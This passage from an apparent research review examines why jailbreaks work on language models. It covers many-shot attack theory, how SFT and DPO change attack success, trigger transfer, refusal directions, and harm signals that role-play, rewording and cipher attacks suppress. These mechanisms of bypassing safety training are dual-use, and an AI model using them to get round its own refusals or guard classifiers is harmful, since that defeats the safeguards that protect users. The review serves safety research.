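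Their formula for a sufficient prompt length is nearly the same as the one above, with ln 4 in place of ln 2, but it counts sentences instead of demonstrations. The theorem also drops the assumption that each behaviour does not depend on its context. It requires only that the average evidence per sentence stay above some minimum, however long the text becomes.

Further theorems in the paper cover defences. A fixed safety prompt at the start forces the attacker to add text in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also count as evidence for the safe component, but a few-shot attacker avoids this by writing the assistant's replies as well. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that this method comes close to the best possible trade-off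 between reward and drift from the original model. In Wolf and colleagues' theory, though, it forces the attacker to add only $\ln n/\Delta$ sentences, or about five for 100 answers if $\Delta$ is 1.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat. They couldn't extract a harmful component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to express disagreeable attitudes and used it as a stand-in. When they fed the chat model text written by this copy, its behaviour turned negative within a few sentences, close to the three that their fitted curve implied. A safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Across their experiments, they estimated $\ln(1/\lambda)$ at between 18 and 30 and $\Delta$ at between 5 and 20. In the worst case for the attacker, with a harmful weight of about one in ten trillion, seven sentences would be enough to reach an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1.

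These experiments show that the mechanism can operate in a real model, but they tested attitudes, such as disagreeableness and opposition to immigration. Dangerous instructions might be harder to elicit. The estimates also depend on how closely the fine-tuned copy resembles anything inside the chat model.

The theorem's most questionable assumption is that the harmful component stays harmful after every possible prompt. Wolf and colleagues point out that a model can always be split into two components, but that doesn't guarantee that either one will stay harmful after every prompt. A model's harmful behaviours might all end after a sentence or two, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply.

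Wolf and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The theorem covers only the model's next sentence, whereas useful instructions may run to several pages. It also assumes a prompt built from the harmful component, which a real attacker can't access, although the experiments suggest that a substitute can work. Because a rarer behaviour takes a longer prompt to trigger, a cap on prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model.

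Su and colleagues responded to the single-sentence limit with a theory about longer passages. They separate a prompt's subject from its wording and let the attacker change only the wording. They prove a lower bound on the chance that a jailbreak exists. The bound rises with the attacker's power and with the number of possible harmful answers relative to safe ones. But they assume much of what a sceptic would dispute, namely that safety training leaves harmful answers possible and that rewording can move the model a certain distance towards them. They also count a prompt as a jailbreak once the total probability of a harmful answer passes a small threshold. With a threshold of 1%, an attacker might need about 100 attempts to get one harmful answer.

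Wolf and colleagues also raise the possibility that RLHF makes harmful behaviour rarer but easier to trigger. Their estimate of $\Delta$ was about five times higher for the chat model than for the pretrained one, perhaps because tuning separates the two behaviours more sharply, which makes each harmful sentence clearer evidence of the harmful one. In the first worked example, cutting $\lambda$ from 0.1 to one in a million raised the sufficient number of demonstrations from 6 to 17. If the same training also raised $\Delta$ from 1 to 5, the number would fall to 4, so the tuned model could be easier to attack than the original. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture because the estimates come from stand-ins for the real components and cover only two attitudes.

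## The same model before and after preference tuning

Wolf and colleagues conjectured that RLHF might make harmful behaviour rarer but easier to trigger. An attack success rate can't test this because it depends on both how unlikely the behaviour is at first and how much each demonstration raises its probability. Researchers can separate the two by running the same attack on one model at several points in its training.

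### Claude's power law during training

Anil and colleagues ran many-shot attacks on models from the Claude 2.0 family at several points during SFT and reinforcement learning, which used ordinary training data meant to make the model helpful, harmless and honest. At each point they fitted their power law to the probability of harmful answers. They followed the insult task through both kinds of training and the deception task through reinforcement learning. In every case the intercept rose, meaning that harmful answers became less likely to begin with, but the exponent did not fall, so demonstrations still raised their probability at least as fast as before. Training barely changed the floor $K$, although raising it could have limited the attack at any prompt length.

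The power law shows how much protection a higher intercept gives. If $K$ is 0, the negative log-probability falls to a chosen level $L$ when the number of demonstrations is

$$
n=\left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}
$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the exponent $1/\alpha$ is 2, so doubling $C$ quadruples the number of demonstrations needed. In the bread example, where $C$ was 8, the model said "yes" 61% of the time after 256 demonstrations. If further training raised $C$ to 16, reaching 61% would take 1,024 demonstrations. Someone who tested the model with a single demonstration would see a much larger improvement, because the chance of "yes" would drop from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 9 million.

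The demonstrations in Anil and colleagues' longest prompts averaged about 340 tokens, so 1,024 of them would need about 350,000 tokens. Many models can't fit that many, though those with the largest context windows can. Anil and colleagues therefore think a higher intercept may be enough for a model with a limited context window, but they doubt it is a long-term solution. An attacker can also lower the intercept again by combining the demonstrations with another jailbreak.

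The Bayesian formulas suggest a much smaller benefit. Doubling $C$ made "yes" about 3,000 times less likely after one demonstration. With $\Delta$ at 1, an attacker could offset that reduction with eight more demonstrations, compared with 768 under the power law. Both kinds of formula imply that ordinary training delays the attack without stopping it.

The rise in the intercept may also overstate how much more often the models would refuse. Reinforcement learning changes a model's writing style as well as its willingness to comply, so the answers that Anil and colleagues had prepared can become less likely even if the model would still comply in its own words. It can also change how evenly a model spreads probability over possible answers, but the team's extra tests ruled out this second effect as the main cause of the rise. The curves cover only a few dozen demonstrations, so they don't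 show whether the exponent changes in longer prompts.

### SFT and DPO in toy models

Nobody has a list of the behaviours inside Claude, so it is hard to say what training did to each one. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models on artificial data. Five random processes generated equal amounts of the data, each producing strings of symbols with its own typical patterns. The models had the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and between 8 and 114 million parameters. When a prompt contained several strings from one process, all but the smallest models used them as demonstrations, identifying the process and predicting its next symbols better.

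The researchers then treated one process as the desired behaviour and the other four as unwanted. For SFT, they trained the models further on strings from the desired process alone. For DPO, they paired a string from the desired process with one from an unwanted process and marked the desired one as better. After each kind of training, they tried to bring the unwanted processes back with demonstrations, and fitted their Bayesian law to the results. The law has separate parameters for the prior weight of each process and for how much probability the model gives to the right symbols once it has identified the process.

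Small amounts of SFT mainly changed the prior, which shifted abruptly to the desired process after a certain amount of training. Larger models needed more training to reach this shift. The models retained what they had learned about the unwanted processes, so demonstrations could bring those processes back. Heavier SFT also damaged what the models had learned about them.

DPO changed the models' knowledge of all five processes and made them worse at predicting the desired one. Arora and colleagues think this probably happens because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. In the egg example, the loss fell from 0.69 to 0.63 when training doubled the probability of the good answer and halved that of the bad one. If the good answer's probability had instead halved and the bad one's had fallen to a tenth of its original value, the loss would have been slightly lower, at 0.62.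 The probability lost by both answers would have gone to answers that nobody had judged.

If DPO also damages a real model's knowledge of harmful behaviour, demonstrations would have less knowledge to draw out, which would protect the model more deeply than a lower prior would. The toy experiments are only weak evidence for this, because the models saw no requests and never learned to refuse. Their DPO pairs contrasted unrelated strings, whereas real pairs contrast two answers to one question. The Bayesian law's typical error also rose from 2.8% of the average probability before training to 7.0% after SFT and 8.5% after DPO, so its parameters are least reliable in the models where they changed most.

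### Llama 3.1 before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues made a similar comparison with a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in a pretrained version (Base) and a version tuned to act as an assistant (Instruct). They filled each version's context window with demonstrations from six datasets. One was a set of harmful requests and answers they built from HarmBench, three tested for undesirable personality traits, and two tested reasoning.

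Instruct had a lower prior than Base for the harmful answers and the undesirable traits. But with enough demonstrations, the posterior for these behaviours approached 100% in both models. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning made the behaviours less likely at first without removing the model's knowledge of them. They suggest that developers may use too little computation on tuning, compared with pretraining, to do more than lower the prior.

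This agrees with the results for Claude, where the starting point changed but the speed of learning from demonstrations did not fall. Neither study reports the large increase in speed that Wolf and colleagues' conjecture suggests, though their methods differ too much for the results to refute it.

The high posterior is less alarming than it sounds, because the behaviour that the demonstrations bring back may still include some refusals, just as the bread enthusiast didn't always say "yes". Under the law, the posterior always approaches 100% unless the two behaviours are equally likely to produce the demonstrated answers, so the finding mainly shows that instruction tuning didn't make them equally likely.

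Tuning may have done more than lower the prior of harmful answers. Instruct generally learned better from demonstrations than Base did, but not on the HarmBench set. Instruct differs from Base by Meta's entire tuning process, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

### Attacks on SFT and DPO models

Researchers can isolate the effect of preference tuning by comparing an SFT model with the same model after DPO. Su and colleagues did this in the experiment that also tested their modified form of DPO, with its reminder about ethical standards. They started with a version of Mistral 7B, an open model. According to *Breaking Jailbreaks*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, that version had already gone through safety training based on a written set of principles, so any benefit from DPO came on top of that training. The table shows the attack success rate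 (ASR) in percent.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Modified DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain requests | 32.25 | 27.50 | 23.50 |
| HarmBench, average of 11 tests | 44.47 | 42.00 | 36.95 |
| AdvBench, plain requests | 6.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AdvBench, average of 11 tests | 40.09 | 28.40 | 20.89 |

The 11 tests are the plain requests and ten kinds of jailbreak. On HarmBench, DPO reduced the average attack success rate by only 2.5 percentage points. It did better than SFT on six tests and worse on five, including a collection of human-written jailbreaks. On 100 requests from AdvBench, the average fell by 11.7 points, largely because DPO roughly halved the success of some automated attacks. One of these worked 91% of the time on the SFT model and 44% after DPO.

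*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) reports a larger difference. An adversarial trigger is a string of text, often meaningless to a person, that an automated search finds and adds to a harmful request. Earlier work had suggested that a trigger found on one model would often work on others. Meade and colleagues tested this on 13 open models by measuring how much the triggers raised the ASR. In the six models with preference tuning, triggers from other models raised it by almost nothing on average. Several models with SFT alone were much more vulnerable, though at least one also resisted.

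The preference-tuned models also tended to resist triggers designed for them. On Llama-2-Chat 13B, such triggers raised the ASR by an average of 4 points. After 100 steps of the search, the ASR had not increased on two preference-tuned models, but it had risen by 40 points or more on the SFT models in the same comparison.

Meade and colleagues also tested whether SFT could copy this resistance from a preference-tuned model. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 7B to imitate the answers of Llama-2-Chat 7B. The resulting model refused ordinary harmful requests almost as reliably as the original, but triggers easily made it comply. A model can evidently learn to refuse without becoming hard to attack, so testing it only on ordinary harmful requests would miss this weakness.

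This doesn't prove that the preference-tuning method made the original robust. Testers had searched several of the preference-tuned models extensively for weaknesses, and developers could use the findings to improve them. The copy learned from answers to ordinary conversations, which probably contained far fewer attacks. In the one test that used the same data for both methods, Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model by SFT and by DPO, and the two versions were about equally vulnerable. The researchers suggest the model may have been too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work properly.

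Model size can't be the whole explanation, because *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) found no clear advantage for DPO in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Its SFT and DPO training data came from the same source, and its attack prompts adapted to the models' answers. Both methods lowered the ASR in all four comparisons, but DPO did better than SFT in only one. In one test of the larger model, SFT lowered the ASR by 26 points and DPO by three. But the DPO training used only 240 pairs, so the result doesn't rule out the other suggestion, that DPO needs more data.

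### Safety scores from stage to stage

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes copies of its Olmo models from each stage of training, so outsiders can see where safety improves. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. After pretraining, Ai2 makes an Instruct version and a Think version, which reasons before it answers. Each goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of final answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 judged unsafe on two collections of harmful requests.

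| Stage | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Nearly all the improvement came with SFT. DPO then made both versions less safe. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss on SORRY-Bench, but neither final model was as safe as the Instruct version after SFT. On AILuminate, the final Instruct model gave about twice as many unsafe answers as the SFT version.

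Results differed for the larger Think model, which has 32 billion parameters. In Ai2's own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), its HarmBench safety score (higher is safer) rose from 66.5 after SFT to 69.7 after DPO and 73.5 in the final version. On a second safety test, WildGuard-Test, DPO raised the score only from 86.3 to 86.5. Version 3.1 of the model reached 89.7 on HarmBench, a much bigger gain than the one from DPO.

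The 7B and 32B results come from different tests and judges, so model size may not be why they disagree. The results also mostly concern harmful requests in general, not few-shot or cipher attacks. We can't predict from these scores whether a given DPO stage will make a model safer. Each stage also used different data as well as a different method.

### The same method with different data

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) gave three instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models further DPO training on pairs judged for safety. They then tried two jailbreaks, a role-play prompt and a prompt that discourages the usual wording of refusals. The average attack success rate fell from 41.1% to 2.7% for the role-play prompt and from 28.8% to 1.7% for the other. The models also refused more harmless questions, with the rate rising from 20.5% to 27.7%.

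DPO had the opposite effect in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026), which trained a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on 60,000 preference pairs that rewarded general helpfulness. The model had learned to refuse during SFT, and DPO lowered its refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests by an average of 32.2 points. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, lowered it by 16.9 points. Neither kind of training was meant to affect safety, and the models apparently lost some of their refusals because nothing in the new training rewarded keeping them. The same thing may have happened to Olmo 3 7B during DPO, though Latif and colleagues didn't test this.

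The loss also depended on the text used at the end of pretraining. Lu and colleagues trained another version of the model on safety-related text, such as harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe answers, for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After SFT the two versions refused about equally often, but the version with safety text lost only 24.0 points during DPO and 6.1 during the arithmetic training. It also refused more harmless requests. The benefit almost disappeared when safety text made up only about 0.01% of pretraining.

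*Follow the Gradient* (2026) shows that filtering the training data, without changing the method, reduced the success rate of an automated attack from 47.7% to 37.0% on Qwen 3 1.7B and from 38.0% to 30.3% on Llama 3.2 1B. Removing examples at random didn't help, so the improvement wasn't due to training on less data. Both reductions are larger than the 2.5-point improvement Su and colleagues got on HarmBench by adding DPO, although the models and attacks differ.

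The tuning method also affects resistance. With the same starting model and preference pairs, Su and colleagues' modified DPO did at least as well as ordinary DPO in every test, and its average ASR was about 5 points lower on HarmBench and 7.5 points lower on AdvBench. But the researchers first had to identify the harmful prompts in the data, which ordinary DPO does not require.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, none of which stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the training metrics looked perfect, but the model's answers didn't change at all.

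This is possible because those measures usually compare how far the probabilities of the two answers have shifted, not how likely the answers now are. Suppose a model would give a certain refusal once in a million attempts, and DPO raises that to once in ten thousand while the probability of the harmful answer stays the same. The pair counts as correctly ranked, even though the model still almost never gives that refusal. The report on the Portuguese model warns that this can happen when a model has a strong tendency to comply and the dataset is small.

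### Differences due to chance

Some of the differences between SFT and DPO models may be due to chance. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 existing models with 1 billion parameters, three pretrained on each of 25 text collections. They gave every model the same SFT and DPO twice, changing only the order of the examples, and tested the resulting 150 models on about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

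The choice of pretraining text explained about half of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse. The particular pretraining run explained another 32%, and the order of the examples in SFT and DPO explained 19%. Chang and colleagues estimate that a single model's result typically differs by 3.4 points from the average for its pretraining text. Most of that error comes from the pretraining run, which doesn't affect a comparison between an SFT model and its own DPO version. But their figures imply that example order alone typically moves the result by about two points.

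If larger models vary as much, the 2.5-point gain on HarmBench in Su and colleagues' experiment could easily be due to chance. The 11.7-point gain on AdvBench is harder to attribute to chance. Results for individual attacks are less stable than averages. When Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the examples, a different one of the 91 jailbreak templates became the most effective in a third of the comparisons. It would therefore be unwise to draw strong conclusions from which five HarmBench tests went against DPO.

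A fair test of preference tuning would start several runs from one SFT model. Half would continue with SFT on the preferred answers, and half would use DPO on the full pairs, with the same prompts and amount of training. Without the extra SFT, a benefit from more safety training could look like a benefit from preferences. The DPO runs would also train on the rejected answers, but researchers can't remove this difference because learning from bad answers is part of the method they are testing.

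### Later fine-tuning and the depth of the change

A small amount of later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can undo much of a model's training to refuse, which suggests that this training leaves the ability to give harmful answers largely intact. To measure the effect, Guan and colleagues took versions of their models with and without DPO safety training and fine-tuned both on ordinary instructions. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

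| Model | Role-play prompt, before | After | Refusal-wording prompt, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safety DPO | 41.1 | 73.5 | 28.8 | 39.4 |
| With safety DPO | 2.7 | 43.6 | 1.7 | 14.9 |

After the harmless fine-tuning, the role-play prompt worked slightly more often on the DPO models than it had on the original models before DPO. But the DPO models were still safer than models that had received the same fine-tuning without DPO. Before the fine-tuning, DPO had cut the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 25 with the role-play prompt and 23 with the other prompt. After it, the factor was a little under four for both. These figures are rough because each rate is an average over three models.

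Fine-tuning restored the harmful answers too easily for DPO to have erased the knowledge behind them, which fits the results for Claude and Llama. The same fine-tuning also made the models without safety DPO much easier to attack, so it may have taught all the models to comply more readily as well as weakening what DPO had taught. The results therefore don't show that the safety training was unusually fragile.

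## What safety tuning changes inside the network

If a little harmless fine-tuning can bring harmful answers back, safety training probably leaves much of what produces them in place. Researchers can check this by comparing a model's weights before and after safety training, and by recording its activations, the lists of numbers each layer computes while the model processes a prompt. Jain and colleagues did both in small models they trained by SFT and by DPO on the same data.

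### An artificial language of tasks and objects

Jain and colleagues invented a language in which harm depends on the combination of task and object, just as "design" is harmless when paired with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". An object is a string of 15 to 25 symbols built by a grammar, a set of rules for assembling strings from smaller parts. A task replaces each symbol with another by a fixed rule. Each prompt contains two tasks. If the first turns A into B and the second turns B into C, the correct output for A is C.

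The grammar produces two kinds of object. Of the ten tasks in safety training, eight are safe and two unsafe for the first kind, and two are safe and eight unsafe for the second. A prompt counts as unsafe if both its tasks are unsafe for its object, and the model should then output only a "null" symbol, which represents a refusal. Two more tasks never appear in safety training. Each does exactly the same thing as one of the ten but has a different symbol. These two tasks represent an encoding that the model can read but its safety training missed.

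The models had about 3 million parameters. After the models had learned the grammar and the tasks, the researchers gave them one of three kinds of safety training. SFT used only the preferred outputs, which were null symbols for unsafe prompts and correct answers for safe ones. DPO paired each preferred output with a rejected output of the other kind. Unlearning, which developers often use to make a model forget private data, raises the probability of the preferred output and separately lowers that of the rejected one. The researchers tried each method with a medium and a small learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. At the medium rate, their DPO differed slightly from the standard version by giving the rejected output only a tenth of the weight of the preferred one.

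### How the change in the weights works

Safety training hardly changed how these models processed safe prompts. It made a small change to the weights that acted mainly on unsafe prompts and moved their activations into a separate cluster. The models responded to prompts in this cluster with null symbols. They also became less sensitive to small changes in an unsafe prompt, which should make it harder to find a variation that gets an answer. All of these effects were stronger with DPO and unlearning than with SFT.

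To measure the clustering, Jain and colleagues averaged the activations for safe prompts, $\mu_S$, and for unsafe prompts, $\mu_U$. They then compared each prompt's activation $a(x)$ with both averages:

$$
\tau(x)=\lVert a(x)-\mu_U\rVert-\lVert a(x)-\mu_S\rVert
$$

The quantity $\tau$ is a prompt's distance from the unsafe average minus its distance from the safe average. A prompt at a distance of 5 from the unsafe average and 2 from the safe average has a $\tau$ of 3. A negative $\tau$ means the prompt is closer to the unsafe average.

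The clusters come from the change in the weights. If $W$ is a layer's weights before safety training, $\Delta W$ is the change and $h$ is the activation coming in, the layer now computes

$$
(W+\Delta W)\,h=Wh+\Delta W\,h
$$

For safe prompts, $\Delta W\,h$ is close to zero. For unsafe prompts it is larger, and it points in a direction that $W$ could hardly produce by itself. A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show the idea:

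$$
W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}
$$

Before training, the second output is zero for every input. A safe prompt with $h=(2,0)$ gives $(2,0)$ both before and after training. An unsafe prompt with $h=(1,1)$ also gave $(2,0)$ before training, but now gives $(2,3)$. The second output has become a marker for unsafe prompts, which later layers can use to trigger a refusal. In linear algebra terms, the outputs of $\Delta W$ lie mostly in the left null space of $W$, the directions $W$ can't reach.

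Jain and colleagues also tested whether this change causes the refusals. They replaced $\Delta W$ with $\alpha\,\Delta W$ and varied $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to above 1 pushed the clusters further apart, and values above 1 made the SFT model more resistant to jailbreaks without making it worse on safe prompts.

### Why attacks get past it

In the two-number example, an attack succeeds if it makes the incoming activation of an unsafe prompt look like $(1.9, 0.1)$. The layer then outputs $(2, 0.3)$, which is almost what it outputs for a safe prompt. In Jain and colleagues' successful attacks, the activations were also close to those of safe prompts, so $\Delta W$ had little effect. The more effective kinds of attack produced activations that were closer to those of safe prompts.

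They tested three kinds of jailbreak. The first pairs a safe task with an unsafe one, and the second mixes the two kinds of object in one string. Both represent competing objectives. The third represents mismatched generalization and uses one of the two tasks left out of safety training. The table shows the models' accuracy, in percent, at carrying out instructions instead of outputting null symbols.

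| Training | Learning rate | Plain unsafe prompt | Mixed tasks | Mixed objects | Unfamiliar task symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Small | 72.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 100 |
| SFT | Medium | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO | Small | 40.7 | 56.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| DPO | Medium | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Unlearning | Small | 31.2 | 51.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| Unlearning | Medium | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

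At the medium learning rate, using preference tuning (DPO) instead of SFT lowered the success rate of mixed tasks, an attack made of familiar parts, from 88.1% to 31.5%. It lowered the success rate of unfamiliar symbols, the stand-in for a cipher, only from 100% to 96.1%. The larger learning rate helped against mixed tasks but made the DPO and unlearning models slightly more vulnerable to unfamiliar symbols.

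The first column of results may not quite show attack success rates. The SFT model at the medium rate scored 51.6% for following plain unsafe instructions but also 99.8% for outputting null symbols on such prompts, and these can't be shares of the same outputs. Perhaps the researchers scored each symbol with the earlier symbols of the harmful answer already filled in. If so, the figures measure how readily a model continues a harmful answer.

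The finding about activations is also less surprising because Jain and colleagues examined only attacks that worked. A model that is about to carry out an instruction will naturally process it much like other instructions it carries out.

A toy model can show that a mechanism is possible, but not that a chatbot uses it. In this one, a simple rule defines harm, every refusal is identical, and the model can read every "encoding" perfectly. The experiment also includes no demonstrations, so it can't represent a few-shot attack. Jain and colleagues did look for the same clusters in real models, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe instructions, and found them in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B but not in the pretrained versions. Meta hadn't released a Llama 2 model with instruction tuning and no safety tuning, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. It also doesn't show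 whether DPO works differently from SFT in a model of that size.

### A small offset, a few tokens and a single direction

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) found similarly limited changes in a language model trained on real text, which had learned through DPO to avoid toxic language. According to *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024), the model learned a small offset, spread over its layers, that kept its activations away from regions that trigger toxic text. The vectors that produce such text were still in the model, and Lee and colleagues could bring the toxicity back by pushing the activations into those regions. In Arora and colleagues' toy models, by contrast, DPO damaged the models' knowledge.

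Qi and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment. An answer that opens with "I can't" will almost certainly continue as a refusal. If an attack gets the model past that opening, the training has much less influence on the rest. This would explain why dictating a cheerful opening worked on GPT-4, and it may also help explain few-shot attacks, whose demonstrations show an assistant starting to answer straight away.

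*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) found signs of this contest in attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. Disabling certain heads in Llama-2-Chat 7B made jailbreaks work more often, while disabling certain others made them work less often. The researchers interpret the first group as supporting refusal and the second as supporting continuation of the text, which is roughly what we would expect to see inside a network with competing objectives.

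Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in a model's activations can control whether it refuses. They averaged the activations at the end of harmful prompts, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference. Scaled to a length of 1, this is the refusal direction $r$. It can be removed from any activation $h$ by subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along it:

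$$
h'=h-(r\cdot h)\,r
$$

Removing the direction $r$ from models' activations made them answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the activations and the behaviour changed as a result. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) later confirmed that jailbreak prompts lower the activation along this direction. Jain and colleagues found something similar in their toy models. After DPO, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the spread among unsafe activations in one layer, compared with 12% among safe ones. But models don't have to depend on one direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model to have several, each able to produce refusals.

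Later training may hide these mechanisms without removing them. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) studied two small models trained to reason using long worked solutions. Both gave harmful answers to 29% of AdvBench requests, but to only 1% when given the best of three safety prompts. Removing neurons associated with reasoning also made the models safer, whereas removing 20% of neurons at random did not. The test was somewhat favourable to this hypothesis, because the researchers spared neurons that were important on safety data built from AdvBench, one of the two benchmarks used in the test.

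### Recognizing harm without refusing

A jailbreak could work by making a request seem harmless or by preventing refusal even though the harm remains visible. Ball and colleagues looked for the first mechanism in four open chat models, using 25 kinds of jailbreak. For each kind that worked well, they averaged the difference in activations between the same requests with and without the jailbreak. Subtracting this "jailbreak vector" while the model ran stopped most successful jailbreaks, even of other kinds. The vector from a few-shot attack in JSON format cut success from 100% to between 0% and 7%, depending on the model, while a random vector of the same size cut it to between 57% and 71%. Different attacks therefore seem to have something in common.

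Jailbreaks may work partly by reducing the model's recognition of harm. Ball and colleagues derived a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless rewrites, and found that successful jailbreaks weakened this signal in most of the models. But larger reductions didn't always make attacks more effective. Hiding the request among poetry tasks was one of the two methods that weakened the signal most, yet it worked only 30% to 63% of the time. An "evil confidant" role-play weakened it less in Qwen 14B but worked 97% of the time.

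The match may have been poor partly because the signal combined harmfulness with refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that these show up at different places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, after the chat format's markers, they cluster by whether the model will refuse. Ball and colleagues took their main measurement at the end-of-instruction marker, although an average over all the tokens gave similar, mostly weaker results.

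*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tested whether the two signals do different things by following harmless requests with a question about whether the requests could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". Pushing its activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The two directions clearly have different effects. It is less certain that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, and the direction may just make such words more likely.

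The refusal signal was generally low under jailbreaks, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the pattern depends on the attack. In Llama 3.1 8B, a role-play attack weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. An attack that rewords the request weakened the harmfulness signal and succeeded even though the refusal signal was active, so the refusal signal can't by itself determine whether the model refuses. An attack that disguises the request as computer code, the closest of the three to a cipher, weakened both signals.

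The harmfulness signal returned once the model began to answer, strongly for the first two attacks and moderately for the code attack. Chua and colleagues take this to mean that the model recognizes what it is writing but has already committed to answering, which fits Qi and colleagues' account. A simpler possibility is that the direction only registers the presence of harmful material in the text, since it came from comparing harmful answers with harmless ones.

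*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) provides the best causal evidence that an attack can bypass refusal without erasing the model's internal signs of harm. In both Llama-2-Chat 7B and Llama 3 8B Instruct, about 20 attention heads, mostly in early layers, responded to plain harmful requests but were suppressed in successful attacks. A similar number, mainly in the middle layers, responded more strongly to the attacks than to the plain requests. The researchers then suppressed just eight of the early heads, with no jailbreak in the prompt, and Llama 3 went from refusing nearly all harmful requests to complying with 95% of them. When they suppressed 21 randomly chosen heads instead, it complied with only 4%.

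This corrects the impression from Jain and colleagues that a successful jailbreak looks safe all the way through the network. The surviving signal is weaker, though, with average activation in the middle layers 44% lower under attack than for plain harmful requests in Llama 2, and 28% lower in Llama 3. The middle-layer heads also responded much more to the wording of the attack than to the harmful request inside it, so the signal may partly indicate that the prompt looks like a jailbreak, rather than that the model has recognized the harm.

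### After many demonstrations

Yin and colleagues pooled many-shot attacks with other kinds, so their figures don't show the effect of demonstrations alone. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* studied demonstrations separately. It measured, at the prompt's final token, how far a harmful request drifted towards the harmless region of a two-dimensional plot that captures the main differences among ordinary harmful and harmless prompts.

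Activations at the final token seem to reflect the coming refusal more than the harmfulness of the request. The drift could therefore mean that the tendency to refuse is weakening while activations a few tokens earlier still represent the harm. It could also come partly from having other questions and answers in the prompt, whatever their content.

Older evidence gives some support to the idea that the model still recognizes a harmful request. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) cites a finding that false or harmful demonstrations influence the network in its later layers, through attention heads that copy misleading content from the prompt. If so, the earlier layers may process the request normally before the copying begins. Researchers could test this by measuring harmfulness at the last token of the request, and refusal after the chat markers,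 as they add demonstrations. Prompts with the same number of harmless demonstrations would show how much of any change is due to the harmful content.

### Whether models register harm in encoded text

There is much less evidence for ciphers, and it is easy to get a misleading result. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied two guard models, which are separate classifiers that label prompts as safe or unsafe. Using only plain text, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell 100 harmful requests from 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They then applied the probe to the same requests in 19 encodings. If it could still tell them apart, the guard had presumably decoded enough of the text to represent the harm internally.

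A standard significance test suggested that this happened with 17 encodings in one guard and 12 in the other, but controlling for the difference in length between harmful and harmless requests reduced those counts to 6 and 7. The most striking case was a Caesar shift, where the first guard appeared to register harm in 77% of the harmful requests and blocked none. The model from which that guard was built couldn't decode this cipher at all, so the probe must have been responding to something else, such as surface features of the encoded text.

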